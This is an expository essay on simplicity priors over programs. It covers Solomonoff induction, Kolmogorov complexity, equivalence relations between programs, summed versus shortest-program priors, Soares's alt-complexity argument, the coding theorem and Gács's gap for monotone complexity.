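# Simplicity priors over programs and program equivalence

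## Programs, functions and simplicity priors

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive, giving simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. In algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs, the hypotheses are programs, and shorter programs count as simpler. Each extra bit halves a program's probability. Ray Solomonoff introduced priors of this kind in 1964 as a general method of prediction. They formalize Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

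A program is distinct from the function it computes, and many different programs can compute the same function. For example, bubble sort and merge sort return the same result for every list of numbers, but they work differently. Bubble sort goes through the list, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until nothing needs swapping. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. On a million numbers, bubble sort may need about a trillion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million.

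Suppose that in some language bubble sort takes 400 bits to write and merge sort takes 700. A prior that halves with every additional bit then makes bubble sort $2^{300}$ times as probable. No number of sorted lists could change that ratio, because the two programs give the same output on every list. Distinguishing them in the prior has no obvious use if the goal is only to predict outputs, but it is useful if running time matters, since merge sort is much faster on long lists.

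### From program texts to predictions

The usual way to turn lengths into probabilities is to use a *prefix-free code*, a set of texts none of which is the beginning of another. The words 0, 10, 110 and 111 form one, so a machine reading from left to right can always detect where a word ends. Any set of texts becomes prefix-free if each text carries its own length in front. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a standard way to do this. Each text is preceded by a run of ones, a zero, and the text's length as a numeral, with as many ones as the numeral has digits. In ordinary binary, the length of a 400-bit text has nine digits, so the text grows to 9 + 1 + 9 + 400 = 419 bits.

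Write $|p|$ for the length of program $p$ in bits. Every prefix-free code obeys the *Kraft inequality*,

$$\sum_p 2^{-|p|} \le 1.$$

To see why, suppose we flip a fair coin forever and record the results as bits. The probability that the sequence begins with $p$ is $2^{-|p|}$. It can begin with at most one word of a prefix-free code, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to at most 1. For the four words above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. For the set of all binary strings, the sum is infinite, because the $2^n$ strings of each length $n$ together contribute 1.

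The *program prior* gives each program $p$ the probability $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. This is the chance that a sequence of fair coin flips produces exactly $p$. If these probabilities sum to less than 1, the remainder is the chance that the flips never produce a program. One can either leave the prior as it is or divide each probability by the sum so that the total is 1.

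What a program computes depends on the machine that runs it, or equivalently on the language it is written in. A *universal machine* can simulate every other machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines universality using a numbered list $T_1, T_2, \dots$ of all machines and a prefix-free code $I$ for the numbers. A machine $U$ is universal if $U(I(i)p) = T_i(p)$ for every $i$ and $p$. Here $I(i)$ specifies which machine to simulate, and $p$ is the input to that machine.

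Once $U$ is in place, the *shortest-program complexity* of a string $x$, better known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

For a function $f$, $K(f)$ is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes $f$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. Most strings of a million bits have no program much shorter than themselves. Complexity depends on $U$, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that $|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$ for every string $x$. The constant is roughly the length of a translator between the two languages, which can easily exceed the complexity of a short string.

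Solomonoff's *universal prior* uses these ingredients to predict sequences. Here $U$ is a *monotone* machine: it reads program bits from left to right, writes output bits as it goes, never erases any, and may run forever. If $x$ is the string of bits observed so far, then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$, and the sum takes in each $p$ that suffices to produce such an output and has no shorter beginning that already does. So $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$, reading coin flips, writes something that starts with $x$.

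Wood and colleagues rearrange this sum in a way that brings out the hypotheses inside it. Every program that produces output splits in exactly one way into a machine's name $I(i)$ and a remainder, so one can collect the terms machine by machine:

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-|I(i)|}\, \lambda_i(x).$$

Here $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$ writes an output beginning with $x$ when its own input is random. Each machine thus acts as a probabilistic hypothesis about the data, and its weight depends on the length of its name. Conversely, Wood and colleagues also prove that any mixture of all such hypotheses, with positive weights that an algorithm can approximate from below, equals the $M$ of some universal machine, apart from its value on the empty string.

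A function is *lower semicomputable*, or approximable from below, if some algorithm, for each $x$, prints a sequence of fractions that never decreases and converges to the function's value. The algorithm need not indicate how close it has come. $M$ is lower semicomputable because an algorithm can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add $2^{-|p|}$ to its total whenever it finds a new program $p$ that produces $x$. Estimates of $K$ instead decrease towards its value, because the length of the shortest program found can only fall as the search continues. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) sorts these notions into a hierarchy in which $K$ is approximable from above but not computable.

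The probability that the next bit is $b$ after the data $x$ is then the conditional probability $M(xb)/M(x)$. This amounts to Bayesian updating on the mixture, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the data and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under the new weights. Solomonoff's central result, as Hutter presents it, is that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable probability distribution generates the data.

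Duplicate programs can change a simplicity prior's predictions. Suppose only two programs are consistent with the data 0101. One has 10 bits and alternates 0 and 1 forever. The other has 13 bits and prints 0101 followed by ones forever. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. Now suppose the language contains seven more 13-bit programs that print exactly what the second program prints. If each program keeps its own weight, the eight duplicates together weigh as much as the first program, and the probability of 0 drops to 1/2. If the eight count as one hypothesis with the weight of a single program, the probability stays at 8/9.

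So grouping the eight texts doesn't change the prediction by itself. The prediction depends on the weight given to the group, which could be the sum of its members' probabilities (the *class weight*) or something smaller, such as the probability of the shortest member. The data can't help with this choice, because programs that print the same thing give the data the same probability. Updating multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the prior.

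### Relations from the finest to the coarsest

A relation on programs is an *equivalence relation* if every program is equivalent to itself, any program equivalent to a second has that second equivalent to it, and two programs equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other. The relation divides the set of programs into *equivalence classes*, each containing all the programs equivalent to a given one. The set of these classes is the *quotient*. Adding up the probabilities inside each class turns a prior over programs into a prior over the quotient.

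Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, order equivalence relations on programs by fineness. One relation is finer than another if any two programs equivalent under the first are also equivalent under the second, so each class of the coarser relation is a union of classes of the finer one. The relations range from the finest, in which each program has its own class, to the coarsest, in which all programs share one class.

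The table lists six relations between these extremes and the examples that distinguish them. It uses the notation of the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which $\lambda x.\,x+1$ is the function that takes $x$ and returns $x+1$.

| Relation | Condition for equivalence | A pair that it merges and the next finer relation does not |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | The programs match symbol for symbol | none |
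| Alpha-equivalence | They match up to the names of bound variables | $\lambda x.\,x$ and $\lambda y.\,y$ |
| Same normal form | Rewriting rules lead both to the same final text | $\lambda x.\,(\lambda y.\,y+1)\,x$ and $\lambda x.\,x+1$ |
| Provable equivalence | A fixed theory proves that they compute the same function | $\lambda x.\,x+1$ and $\lambda x.\,(x+2)-1$ |
| Same function | They agree on every input | "return 0" and "return 1 if the input encodes a proof of 0 = 1, otherwise 0" |
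| Same outputs on a sample | They agree on a chosen finite set of inputs, here 0, 1 and 2 | $\lambda x.\,0$ and $\lambda x.\,x(x-1)(x-2)$ |

A bound variable is a placeholder that a program introduces for its own use, like the $x$ in $\lambda x.\,x$. In *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus*, Selinger (2008) treats terms that differ only in the names of their bound variables as essentially the same, but calls terms "identical" only if they match symbol by symbol.

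Rewriting merges more programs than renaming variables does. The main rule of the lambda calculus, beta-reduction, replaces a function applied to an argument with the function's body, with the argument filled in. For example, it turns $\lambda x.\,(\lambda y.\,y+1)\,x$ into $\lambda x.\,x+1$. A program to which no rule applies is in *normal form*. Having the same normal form is an equivalence relation only if the end result doesn't depend on the order of the steps, since otherwise one program could have two normal forms. Some programs have no normal form because their rewriting never ends, and the simplest convention is to merge these only when they differ just in their variable names.

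The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the example of $x+1$ and $(x+2)-1$. The rules of the pure calculus don't cover addition, so they cannot convert one term into the other, but any theory with basic arithmetic proves them equal in one line. Provable equivalence is coarser than having the same normal form only if the theory can prove that each rewriting step preserves the function. It is finer than computing the same function only if the theory never proves inequivalent programs equivalent.

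Two programs can compute the same function without being provably equivalent in a chosen theory. For example, one program ignores its input and returns 0, while the other returns 1 if its input encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in that theory and 0 otherwise. If the theory is consistent, no such proof exists, so both programs always return 0. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove these two programs equivalent. A stronger theory can, but it cannot prove the equivalence of a similar pair defined using its own proofs. There is also no algorithm that can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

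Merging programs that agree on a finite sample of inputs can group together programs that compute different functions. For example, the polynomial $x(x-1)(x-2)$ matches the constant function 0 at 0, 1 and 2, but equals 6 at 3. Programs that give the same outputs on a chosen sample are *observationally equivalent* on that sample. Adding inputs to the sample can make this relation finer but never coarser.

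Some equivalence relations can't be ordered by fineness. For example, agreement on the inputs 0 and 1 is neither finer nor coarser than agreement on 2 and 3. Any two relations still have a coarsest relation finer than both, in which two programs are equivalent if they are equivalent under both of the original relations. They also have a finest relation coarser than both, in which two programs are equivalent if a chain of programs connects them and each program in the chain is equivalent to the next under at least one of the original relations. Moyen and Simonsen construct two relations that can each be decided with very little memory, but whose combination by chains is undecidable.

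From here on, "equivalent" without qualification means computing the same function on every input. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) defines a property as *extensional* if, of any two equivalent programs, either both have it or neither does. "Returns the list in increasing order" is extensional. A property is *intensional* if equivalent programs can differ in it. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. Selinger counts running time, memory and communication bandwidth among the intensional questions that programmers care about.

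### What merging discards

A prior over functions does not define probabilities for intensional properties. It defines a probability for "sorts the list", but not for "sorts the list with fewer than $n^2$ comparisons" or "finds the answer by searching through candidates". Recovering those probabilities requires knowing how each function's weight is distributed over the programs that compute it, and passing to the quotient discards that information.

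One can merge fewer programs by requiring equivalent programs to compute the same function and also agree in some other respect. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Algorithms, equivalence of* includes relations that also take account of the history of the computation. Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, works with sets of programs that have the same input-output behaviour and similar complexity, which would separate bubble sort from merge sort.

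The most appealing compromise is to merge programs that express the same algorithm, but *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation captures the everyday meaning of "the same algorithm". In everyday speech, bubble sort in Python and bubble sort in C are one algorithm, and merge sort is another. The logician Richard Shore had asked for a relation that captures this usage.

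Part of their case is that competent people disagree about whether two algorithms are the same. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. Textbooks usually give a version that divides and keeps the remainder, and still call it Euclid's algorithm. The subtraction version is slower, but a child who cannot yet divide can carry it out. Whether the two versions count as the same algorithm can depend on the language. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the versions disappears.

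Whether two programs count as the same algorithm can also depend on what the program is for. Suppose two programs compute $f$ and $g$, each in linear time (time proportional to the length of the input) and with very little memory. One way to compute $f(g(x))$ is to compute all of $g(x)$, store it and then run the program for $f$. This takes linear time but needs memory for the whole intermediate result. Another way is to recompute each character of $g(x)$ whenever the program for $f$ needs it, which saves memory but in general takes quadratic time. These are different algorithms on a small device, but the choice between them may pass for an implementation detail on a large computer with time to spare. Even alpha-equivalence, the mildest merging in the table, can discard a difference that matters. Blass and colleagues imagine a program whose variable names are each as long as *War and Peace*.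 Renaming the variables doesn't change the function the program computes, but a real compiler may crash on one version and not the other.

Fixing one judge and one purpose would resolve all these cases, but it would not answer their last argument, which is about transitivity. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion (putting each paper into its place among those already in order) and then merging the stacks in pairs. This is merge sort when each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort when a single stack holds them all. Hardly anyone would say that going from stacks of five papers to stacks of six makes a new algorithm. But if no such step changes the algorithm, then by transitivity merge sort and insertion sort are the same algorithm.

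One could draw a line at some stack size and get a valid, though arbitrary, equivalence relation. The argument therefore counts only against a single relation for all purposes, and Blass and colleagues expect different purposes to require different relations. Others take a similar view. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the sameness of two programs "really a subjective decision". *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) assumes from the start that there is a family of relations, each of which captures the intuition to some degree.

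Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, measures the distance between two such programs rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. The measure uses computable transformations that turn every program into an equivalent one. A chain of these transformations leads from one program to the other. Each transformation's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A chain is as complex as its most complex transformation, and the distance is the complexity of the simplest chain. Deleting comments has low complexity, because one short rule does it safely to all programs. Replacing a brute-force method with a clever one can have high complexity, because the rule must not change what any other program computes.

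For any threshold $r$, "within distance $r$" is then an equivalence relation, give or take a constant, and raising $r$ moves the relation from sameness of text towards sameness of function. Doubrovinski proves that the distances between programs for a single function have no upper bound, so no value of $r$ merges all of them. These relations do not recover the everyday boundary between algorithms, however, because the distance between the two ends of a chain of programs is no greater than the largest step in the chain, so a thousand small changes of stack size cover no more distance than one.

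Assigning one hypothesis to each algorithm is therefore an unpromising compromise between assigning one to each program and one to each function. The designer must first decide which differences between programs matter, and the prior will depend on that decision. Sameness of function has other problems, but it is precisely defined.

### Programs that never halt and programs that output probabilities

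The definition must also cover programs that run forever on some inputs. Such a program computes a *partial* function, which has no value on those inputs. Doubrovinski follows the usual convention that two programs are equivalent if they halt on exactly the same inputs and give the same output whenever they halt. A program that halves even numbers and loops forever on odd ones is therefore not equivalent to one that halves even numbers and returns 0 on odd ones.

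Programs that never halt on some inputs complicate testing on a finite sample. A test on such an input never finishes, so in practice a tester sets a time limit and records "no answer" when it runs out. Under this rule, the order in the table no longer holds. Bubble sort may exceed the limit on a long list that merge sort finishes in time, so the test separates two programs that compute the same function.

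Monotone machines need a different convention, since many of them are supposed to run forever. Their output is the sequence they print, finite or infinite. A program that prints 0101 and halts therefore has the same output as one that prints 0101 and then computes forever without printing anything more. Both kinds of program lead to missing probability in $M$. $M(x)$ is larger than $M(x0) + M(x1)$ because some programs print $x$ and then nothing more. A function that may lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*. If nothing is lost and the total is 1, it is an ordinary probability distribution.

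Programs that output probabilities are equivalent if they define the same semimeasure, that is, if they give every finite string the same probability. Programs that only approximate their probabilities from below are equivalent if the limits agree, even if the approximations differ at every stage.

If the program is instead a machine that turns coin flips into data, two programs are equivalent when their outputs have the same distribution. Machines that give different outputs on the same flips can therefore be equivalent. For example, suppose one machine copies its coin flips to the output and another swaps the 0s and 1s. Their outputs differ in every bit on any given run of flips, but both give each string of $n$ bits probability $2^{-n}$, so they are equivalent as hypotheses about data.

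Even after all such duplicates are merged, different priors can make the same predictions. In a comment on his essay, Lang considers two hypotheses, $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$, and their average, $\nu = \tfrac12\nu_0 + \tfrac12\nu_1$. A prior that gives each of the three weight 1/3 makes the same predictions on all data as one that gives $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$ weight 1/2 each and leaves out $\nu$.

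## The total weight of equivalent programs and the shortest one

Merging equivalent programs leaves open how much weight the merged class should get. Write $[f]$ for the class of all programs that compute the function $f$. Three rules turn a program prior into a prior on functions:

$$W(f) = \sum_{p \in [f]} 2^{-|p|}, \qquad S(f) = 2^{-K(f)}, \qquad C(f) = 2^{-|c(f)|}.$$

The *summed prior* $W$ gives each function its class weight, which is the probability that coin flips produce some program for it. The *shortest-program prior* $S$ counts only the weight of the shortest program in the class. The *canonical prior* $C$ counts only the weight of the *canonical form* $c(f)$, a text the designer has chosen to represent the class, such as the version in some standard layout or the first version in some list. The canonical form can't be shorter than the shortest program, and the shortest program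 is one term of the sum, so $C(f) \le S(f) \le W(f)$ for every function.

If the two sorting programs from the opening example, with 400 and 700 bits, are the only members of their class, then $W$ is $2^{-400} + 2^{-700}$, which is practically equal to $S$. But a designer who cares about speed may choose merge sort, the 700-bit program, as the canonical form. Then $C$ is $2^{-700}$, which lowers sorting's weight by a factor of $2^{300}$ relative to any function whose canonical form is its shortest program. $W$ and $S$ differ noticeably only if a class has many programs about as short as its shortest.

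Duplicate programs, however many there are, change the relative weights of functions only when some functions have disproportionately many of them. Suppose a language lets every program end with a comment, and the comments form a prefix-free code whose probabilities add up to $s$. Each program $p$ then has one variant per comment, and these variants have a total weight of $2^{-|p|} \cdot s$. Every class weight is multiplied by the same factor $s$, so the ratios between functions stay the same.

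### Summation leaves every prediction unchanged

Let $\nu_p(x)$ be the probability that program $p$ assigns to the data $x$. For a deterministic program this is 1 if its output agrees with $x$ and 0 if not. Equivalent programs assign the same probability to all data, so write $\nu_f$ for the value they share within the class $[f]$. The program prior predicts with the mixture $\xi(x)$, and collecting its terms class by class gives

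$$\xi(x) = \sum_p 2^{-|p|}\,\nu_p(x) = \sum_f \Big(\sum_{p \in [f]} 2^{-|p|}\Big)\,\nu_f(x) = \sum_f W(f)\,\nu_f(x).$$

No term is negative, so the order of summation doesn't matter. Regrouping therefore changes neither $\xi(xb)$ nor $\xi(x)$, and the probability of the next bit, $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$, stays the same. The posterior probability of a function, $W(f)\,\nu_f(x)/\xi(x)$, is likewise the sum of the posterior probabilities of its programs.

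A predictor that keeps every program separate makes the same predictions, after any data, as one that merges equivalent programs by summing their weights. This holds even when no algorithm can tell which programs are equivalent. Someone who thinks the program prior overcounts duplicates therefore can't change its predictions by summing them, and would have to change the weights, for example by using $S$ or $C$ instead.

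Switching between $W$ and $S$ can reverse a prediction. Suppose the data have ruled out all but four programs. One has 4 bits and predicts that the next bit is 0. The other three have 5 bits each, are equivalent to each other, and predict 1. Under $W$, the class weights are 2/32 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so 1 has a probability of 3/5. $S$ counts only the shortest program in each class, so the weights are 2/32 and 1/32, which favours 0 by 2 to 1. A forecaster who runs only the shortest surviving program predicts 0 outright.

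### Alt-complexity and arbitrary conventions

The example comes from Soares, in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, who argues that the sum is the better measure of simplicity. Soares replaces $K(f)$ with what he calls *alt-complexity*:

$$\mathrm{alt}(f) = -\log_2 \sum_{p \in [f]} 2^{-|p|} = -\log_2 W(f).$$

If a function $f$ has a single program, $\mathrm{alt}(f)$ is that program's length. Two programs of 17 bits have the same total weight as one program of 16 bits, and 256 programs of equal length have the same total weight as one that is 8 bits shorter. In information theory, $\mathrm{alt}(f)$ is the surprise, in bits, of learning that $f$ is the true function when starting from $W$. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) treats an older, related quantity, $KM(x) = -\log M(x)$, where $M$ is the universal prior, as a kind of description complexity.

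Soares's main argument concerns arbitrary conventions. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene must place the origin somewhere, say in the middle of the room or in a corner, and must decide which way the axes point. These choices lengthen the program, but they don't seem to make the scene more complicated, because any other choice would give the same picture. Summing the weights of equivalent programs formalizes this intuition. Suppose the program needs $n$ bits without the convention and $b$ more bits to pick one of $2^b$ conventions, all of which work. The class then contains $2^b$ programs of $n + b$ bits, and their total weight is $2^b \cdot 2^{-(n+b)} = 2^{-n}$, the same as that of a single $n$-bit program. The convention therefore doesn't reduce the total weight, though it adds $b$ bits to $K$.

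That calculation assumes that all conventions take equally many bits to write down, but usually some take far fewer than others. "Put the origin in the first corner" is shorter than a list of three coordinates to twenty decimal places. The shortest program uses the shortest convention, so $K$ includes only the length of that one, and the gap between $K$ and alt-complexity can be a lot smaller than you would expect from the number of possible conventions.

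Soares looks to physics for evidence that the gap is real. A simple simulation of a relativistic universe must choose an origin and decide which trajectory counts as being at rest, although the laws are the same for every choice. Soares notes that describing each particle's position relative to the others would still require choosing an order in which to go through the particles. More importantly, modern physics seems to multiply such choices. In quantum mechanics, the state of a charged particle involves an angle, its phase, at every point of space and time. Shifting these angles by a different amount at every point makes no measurable difference as long as one also adjusts the electromagnetic potentials to match. Physicists call this freedom a *gauge symmetry*, and choosing a gauge amounts to choosing a whole function from spacetime to the circle. Soares, who warns that his grasp of gauge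 theory is tenuous, concludes that our universe has low alt-complexity and comparatively high $K$. If Occam's razor is right that reality is simple, this counts in favour of alt-complexity as the measure of simplicity.

This inference needs a comparison that the essay doesn't make. Alt-complexity is never higher than $K$, for any function at all, so finding it lower for our physics isn't evidence by itself. Rescale $W$ and $S$ so that each has a total of 1. Learning that $f$ is the true law then favours $W$ over $S$ by a factor of

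$$\frac{W(f)/S(f)}{\text{average of } W(g)/S(g) \text{ over all candidate laws } g},$$

where the average weights each law $g$ by its rescaled $S(g)$. If every candidate law came with the same wealth of interchangeable conventions, the factor would be 1. The argument works only if our laws have more of this redundancy than their rivals. That may well be true, since gauge symmetry looks like a special feature of our physics, but it would take an estimate for the rivals too.

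Commenters on the essay also objected that, for finite strings, $K$ and alt-complexity differ by at most a constant that depends on the language and not on the string. Soares accepts this but thinks it leaves the argument mostly intact. He generously supposes that the constant is 10 bits, so a large cluster of long programs can outweigh the best single program by a factor of up to 1,024. Some possible universes would get nearly all their weight from one short program, and others would be near the 1,024 limit. Soares thinks ours looks like the second kind, and suggests a factor of 512 for illustration.

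The size of the constant therefore matters, as does which single program has almost as much weight as the whole cluster. In physics, this program would run through all gauges, group the results by what an observer would see, and pick one group by a short label. The theorem behind the objection shows how to build such a program.

### The coding theorem

Consider programs that take no input, print a finite string and halt. For a prefix-free universal machine $U$, the class weight of a string $x$ is

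$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

It differs from the universal prior $M(x)$ in that a program must print exactly $x$ and then halt, whereas $M$ also counts programs that print $x$ and continue. The *coding theorem* states that

$$K(x) = -\log_2 m(x) + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an amount that stays below some constant for all $x$. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Leonid Levin proved it, and Gregory Chaitin, who also gave credit to N. Pippenger, did related work independently.

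One direction is immediate. The shortest program for $x$ contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the sum, so $m(x) \ge 2^{-K(x)}$ and $-\log_2 m(x) \le K(x)$.

The other direction is surprising because a string's weight could come from an enormous number of long programs, with no short program among them. The proof shows how to replace the many long programs with one short one. Each infinite sequence of coin flips can be pictured as a point between 0 and 1. The sequences that begin with a given codeword of $l$ bits then fill an interval of length $2^{-l}$, and the intervals of a prefix-free code don't overlap. Giving a string a short codeword therefore means allocating it a large interval.

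An algorithm runs all programs in parallel. For each string $x$ it keeps a running total of the weights of the programs that have already halted with output $x$. Whenever this total passes a new power of 1/2, say $2^{-k}$, the algorithm reserves a new codeword of $k+1$ bits for $x$. If the total passes several powers at once, the algorithm reserves a codeword only for the largest. Let $2^{-k}$ now be the largest power of 1/2 that the total for $x$ ever passes. All the codewords for $x$ together take up at most

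$$2^{-(k+1)} + 2^{-(k+2)} + 2^{-(k+3)} + \dots = 2^{-k} < m(x),$$

so the codewords for all strings need less space than the sum of all $m(x)$, which is at most 1.

The algorithm has to place each codeword without knowing which requests will come later, and it can't move codewords afterwards. For a codeword of $l$ bits, it can take the leftmost free interval that has length $2^{-l}$ and starts at a multiple of $2^{-l}$. For example, successive requests for codewords of 2, 1 and 3 bits receive 00, 1 and 010. Under this rule the free space always consists of intervals of different lengths, each a power of 1/2. If all of them were shorter than a requested length $2^{-l}$, they would add up to less than $2^{-l}$, and granting the request would push the total of the requested lengths above 1. Since that total never exceeds 1, a suitable interval is always free.

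Now define a machine that takes a codeword, runs the same procedure until the algorithm reserves that codeword, and prints the string it was reserved for. On this machine, $x$ has a program of $k+1$ bits, which is at most $-\log_2 m(x) + 2$ because $2^{-k}$ is at least half of $m(x)$. The universal machine can simulate this machine using a fixed number of extra bits, which completes the proof.

Suppose a string has 1,024 programs of 100 bits and no others. Its class weight is $2^{-90}$, and the procedure gives it a codeword of 92 bits. But the program must also contain the decoder, which has to simulate all programs, keep a running total of the weight for each string and assign codewords. In an ordinary language that could easily take hundreds of bits, far more than the 8 bits the codeword saves. The theorem limits how much a cluster can add to a string's weight, but the limit may be high,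 so clusters can still matter for a particular string.

The theorem also limits how many short programs a string can have. If $d$ is the theorem's constant, then $m(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+d}$. Suppose that $x$ has $N$ programs that are $c$ bits longer than its shortest. Their total weight is $N \cdot 2^{-K(x)-c}$, which can't exceed $m(x)$, so $N \le 2^{c+d}$. When $c = 0$, this means that a string of any length has at most $2^d$ shortest programs.

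*Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (Day, 2009) mentions a suggestion that the coding theorem connects Bayes' theorem to Occam's razor. A Bayesian adds up the weights of all explanations, while someone following Occam's razor keeps only the simplest, and for finite strings the two results are within a constant factor of each other. But weights that differ by a constant factor can still lead to opposite predictions. In Soares's example, dropping two of the three 5-bit programs changes the weight of one class by a factor of only 3, yet this flips the prediction from 1 to 0.

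### Regrouping by a computable map

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) extends this result from programs and their outputs to any hypotheses that a simple algorithm can sort into groups. It starts from a weakness of uniform priors, which is that their predictions depend on how we categorize what we observe. Suppose we want to learn what fraction of ravens are black. If we record only "black" or "not black", a uniform prior over the fraction gives an expected value of 1/2. If we instead record "black", "white" or "coloured" and put a uniform prior over the three fractions, the expected fraction of black ravens is 1/3.

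The prior $2^{-K}$ doesn't have this problem, or at least it has it only up to a constant factor. Let $h$ be a map that sends each detailed hypothesis $u$ to a coarser hypothesis $v$, possibly many to one. Hutter proves that

$$\sum_{u\,:\,h(u) = v} 2^{-K(u)} = 2^{-K(v)} \quad \text{up to a constant factor},$$

provided that $h$ is computable and has a short program. So it makes little difference whether we assign weights to the detailed hypotheses and add them up, or assign weights to the coarse hypotheses directly.

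Call the left-hand side $P(v)$. For the upper bound, an algorithm can approximate $P(v)$ from below by computing $h(u)$ for every $u$ and adding up the weights $2^{-K(u)}$ of those with $h(u) = v$, using estimates of $K(u)$ that fall as it runs. The values $P(v)$ also add up to at most 1, so the construction in the coding theorem gives every $v$ a program of about $-\log_2 P(v)$ bits. Hence $P(v)$ is at most a constant times $2^{-K(v)}$. For the lower bound, let $g(v)$ be the first $u$ in some fixed order with $h(u) = v$. Adding a fixed search routine to a program for $v$ gives a program for $g(v)$, so the term for $g(v)$ alone is at least a constant times $2^{-K(v)}$.

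Hutter's theorem doesn't apply when the detailed hypotheses are programs and the coarse ones are functions, because the map $h$ between them isn't computable. $h$ must produce finite texts, and a function on infinitely many inputs isn't one, so $h$ would have to send each program to a name for its function, such as the canonical form of its class. An algorithm that computed this map could also decide whether two programs are equivalent, by computing both canonical forms and comparing them, and no algorithm can decide this for all pairs. Hutter's notation doesn't avoid this problem, because it defines the complexity of a hypothesis as the complexity of its number in a list of machines, and the same hypothesis can appear in such a list under many numbers.

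The proof fails at the step where the algorithm keeps those $u$ that map to $v$. The algorithm only has to confirm each true equivalence eventually, because the running total for each class would then still grow towards its true value. But two programs may agree on the first million inputs and differ on the next one, so no finite number of checks can confirm that they are equivalent. The algorithm may therefore add a program's weight to one class and assign the codeword before finding that the program belongs to another.

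The difficulty disappears if there are only finitely many inputs. The table of all outputs is then a finite string, which we can obtain by running the program on every input until it halts, so the coding theorem applies to tables as it does to any other string. Some infinite cases are also manageable. In *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, Banerjee (2026) proves a coding theorem for the programs that compute reversible transformations leaving a given string, and no other, in place. No algorithm can list all these programs, but Banerjee's proof uses a subset that an algorithm can list and that carries a constant share of the weight.

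### Prefixes of infinite sequences

The universal prior was originally meant for sequence prediction, where a program's output may never end. Here the relevant programs are those whose output begins with the data $x$. Their total weight is $M(x)$, and the length of the shortest one is the *monotone complexity* $Km(x)$. Péter Gács disproved Levin's conjecture that $Km(x)$ and $-\log_2 M(x)$ also differ by at most a constant.

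The allocation of space fails because the requests are now nested. Any program whose output begins with 0101 also has output beginning with 010, so the interval for 0101 may lie inside the interval for 010. Intervals for incompatible strings must still not overlap. A string's total can also keep growing because its extensions gain weight, but only an unbroken interval gives a short codeword.

To see how this wastes space, imagine an opponent who controls the weights. Let $x$ and $y$ be two strings, neither of which is the beginning of the other. The opponent first gives weight 1/16 to $x0$ and to $y0$. The allocator has two options:

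- It can put each of them in its own block of length 1/8 and leave the other half of the block free for later growth. If the opponent then adds nothing more, the allocator has tied up 1/8 for a weight of 1/16.
- It can put them side by side in one block of length 1/8. The opponent then gives weight 1/16 to $x1$ as well, so that $x$ now weighs 1/8 and needs an unbroken interval of that length. Half of the old block belongs to $y$, so the allocator must open a new block. It has now used 3/16 for a weight of 1/8. The opponent can do the same to $y$.

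In both cases the allocator uses at least 3/2 times as much space as the weights require. The opponent can push this factor above 2 by replacing each request with a round of the same game on longer strings, and further rounds raise it without limit. Lengthening the codewords by a constant number of bits would compensate only for a fixed factor. The opponent's strategy is an algorithm that approximates a semimeasure from below, so the universal prior includes this semimeasure as one of its hypotheses and gives each string at least a constant fraction of the weight that the opponent gives it.

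The gap Gács proved grows extremely slowly. Day describes it as a version of the inverse Ackermann function of the string's length, which stays below 5 for any length one could write out in practice. Day proved a larger gap, on the order of $\log \log n$, for infinitely many strings, where $n$ is the length. The gap is at most about the number of bits needed to write down the number $-\log_2 M(x)$, a bound that also appears in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. For a string of a million bits, $\log_2 \log_2 n$ is about 4.3 and $\log_2 n$ is about 20. Day calls the two quantities "very different", which is true in the sense that no constant bounds the gap. But for data of realistic length, the proved difference is only a few bits, and the unknown constants may well be larger.

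The gap arises only because the allocator can't compute in advance which weights will grow. If the data have a probability distribution $\mu$ that an algorithm can compute to any precision, the allocator can lay out all the intervals from the start, so $Km(x)$ is at most $-\log_2 \mu(x)$ plus a constant.

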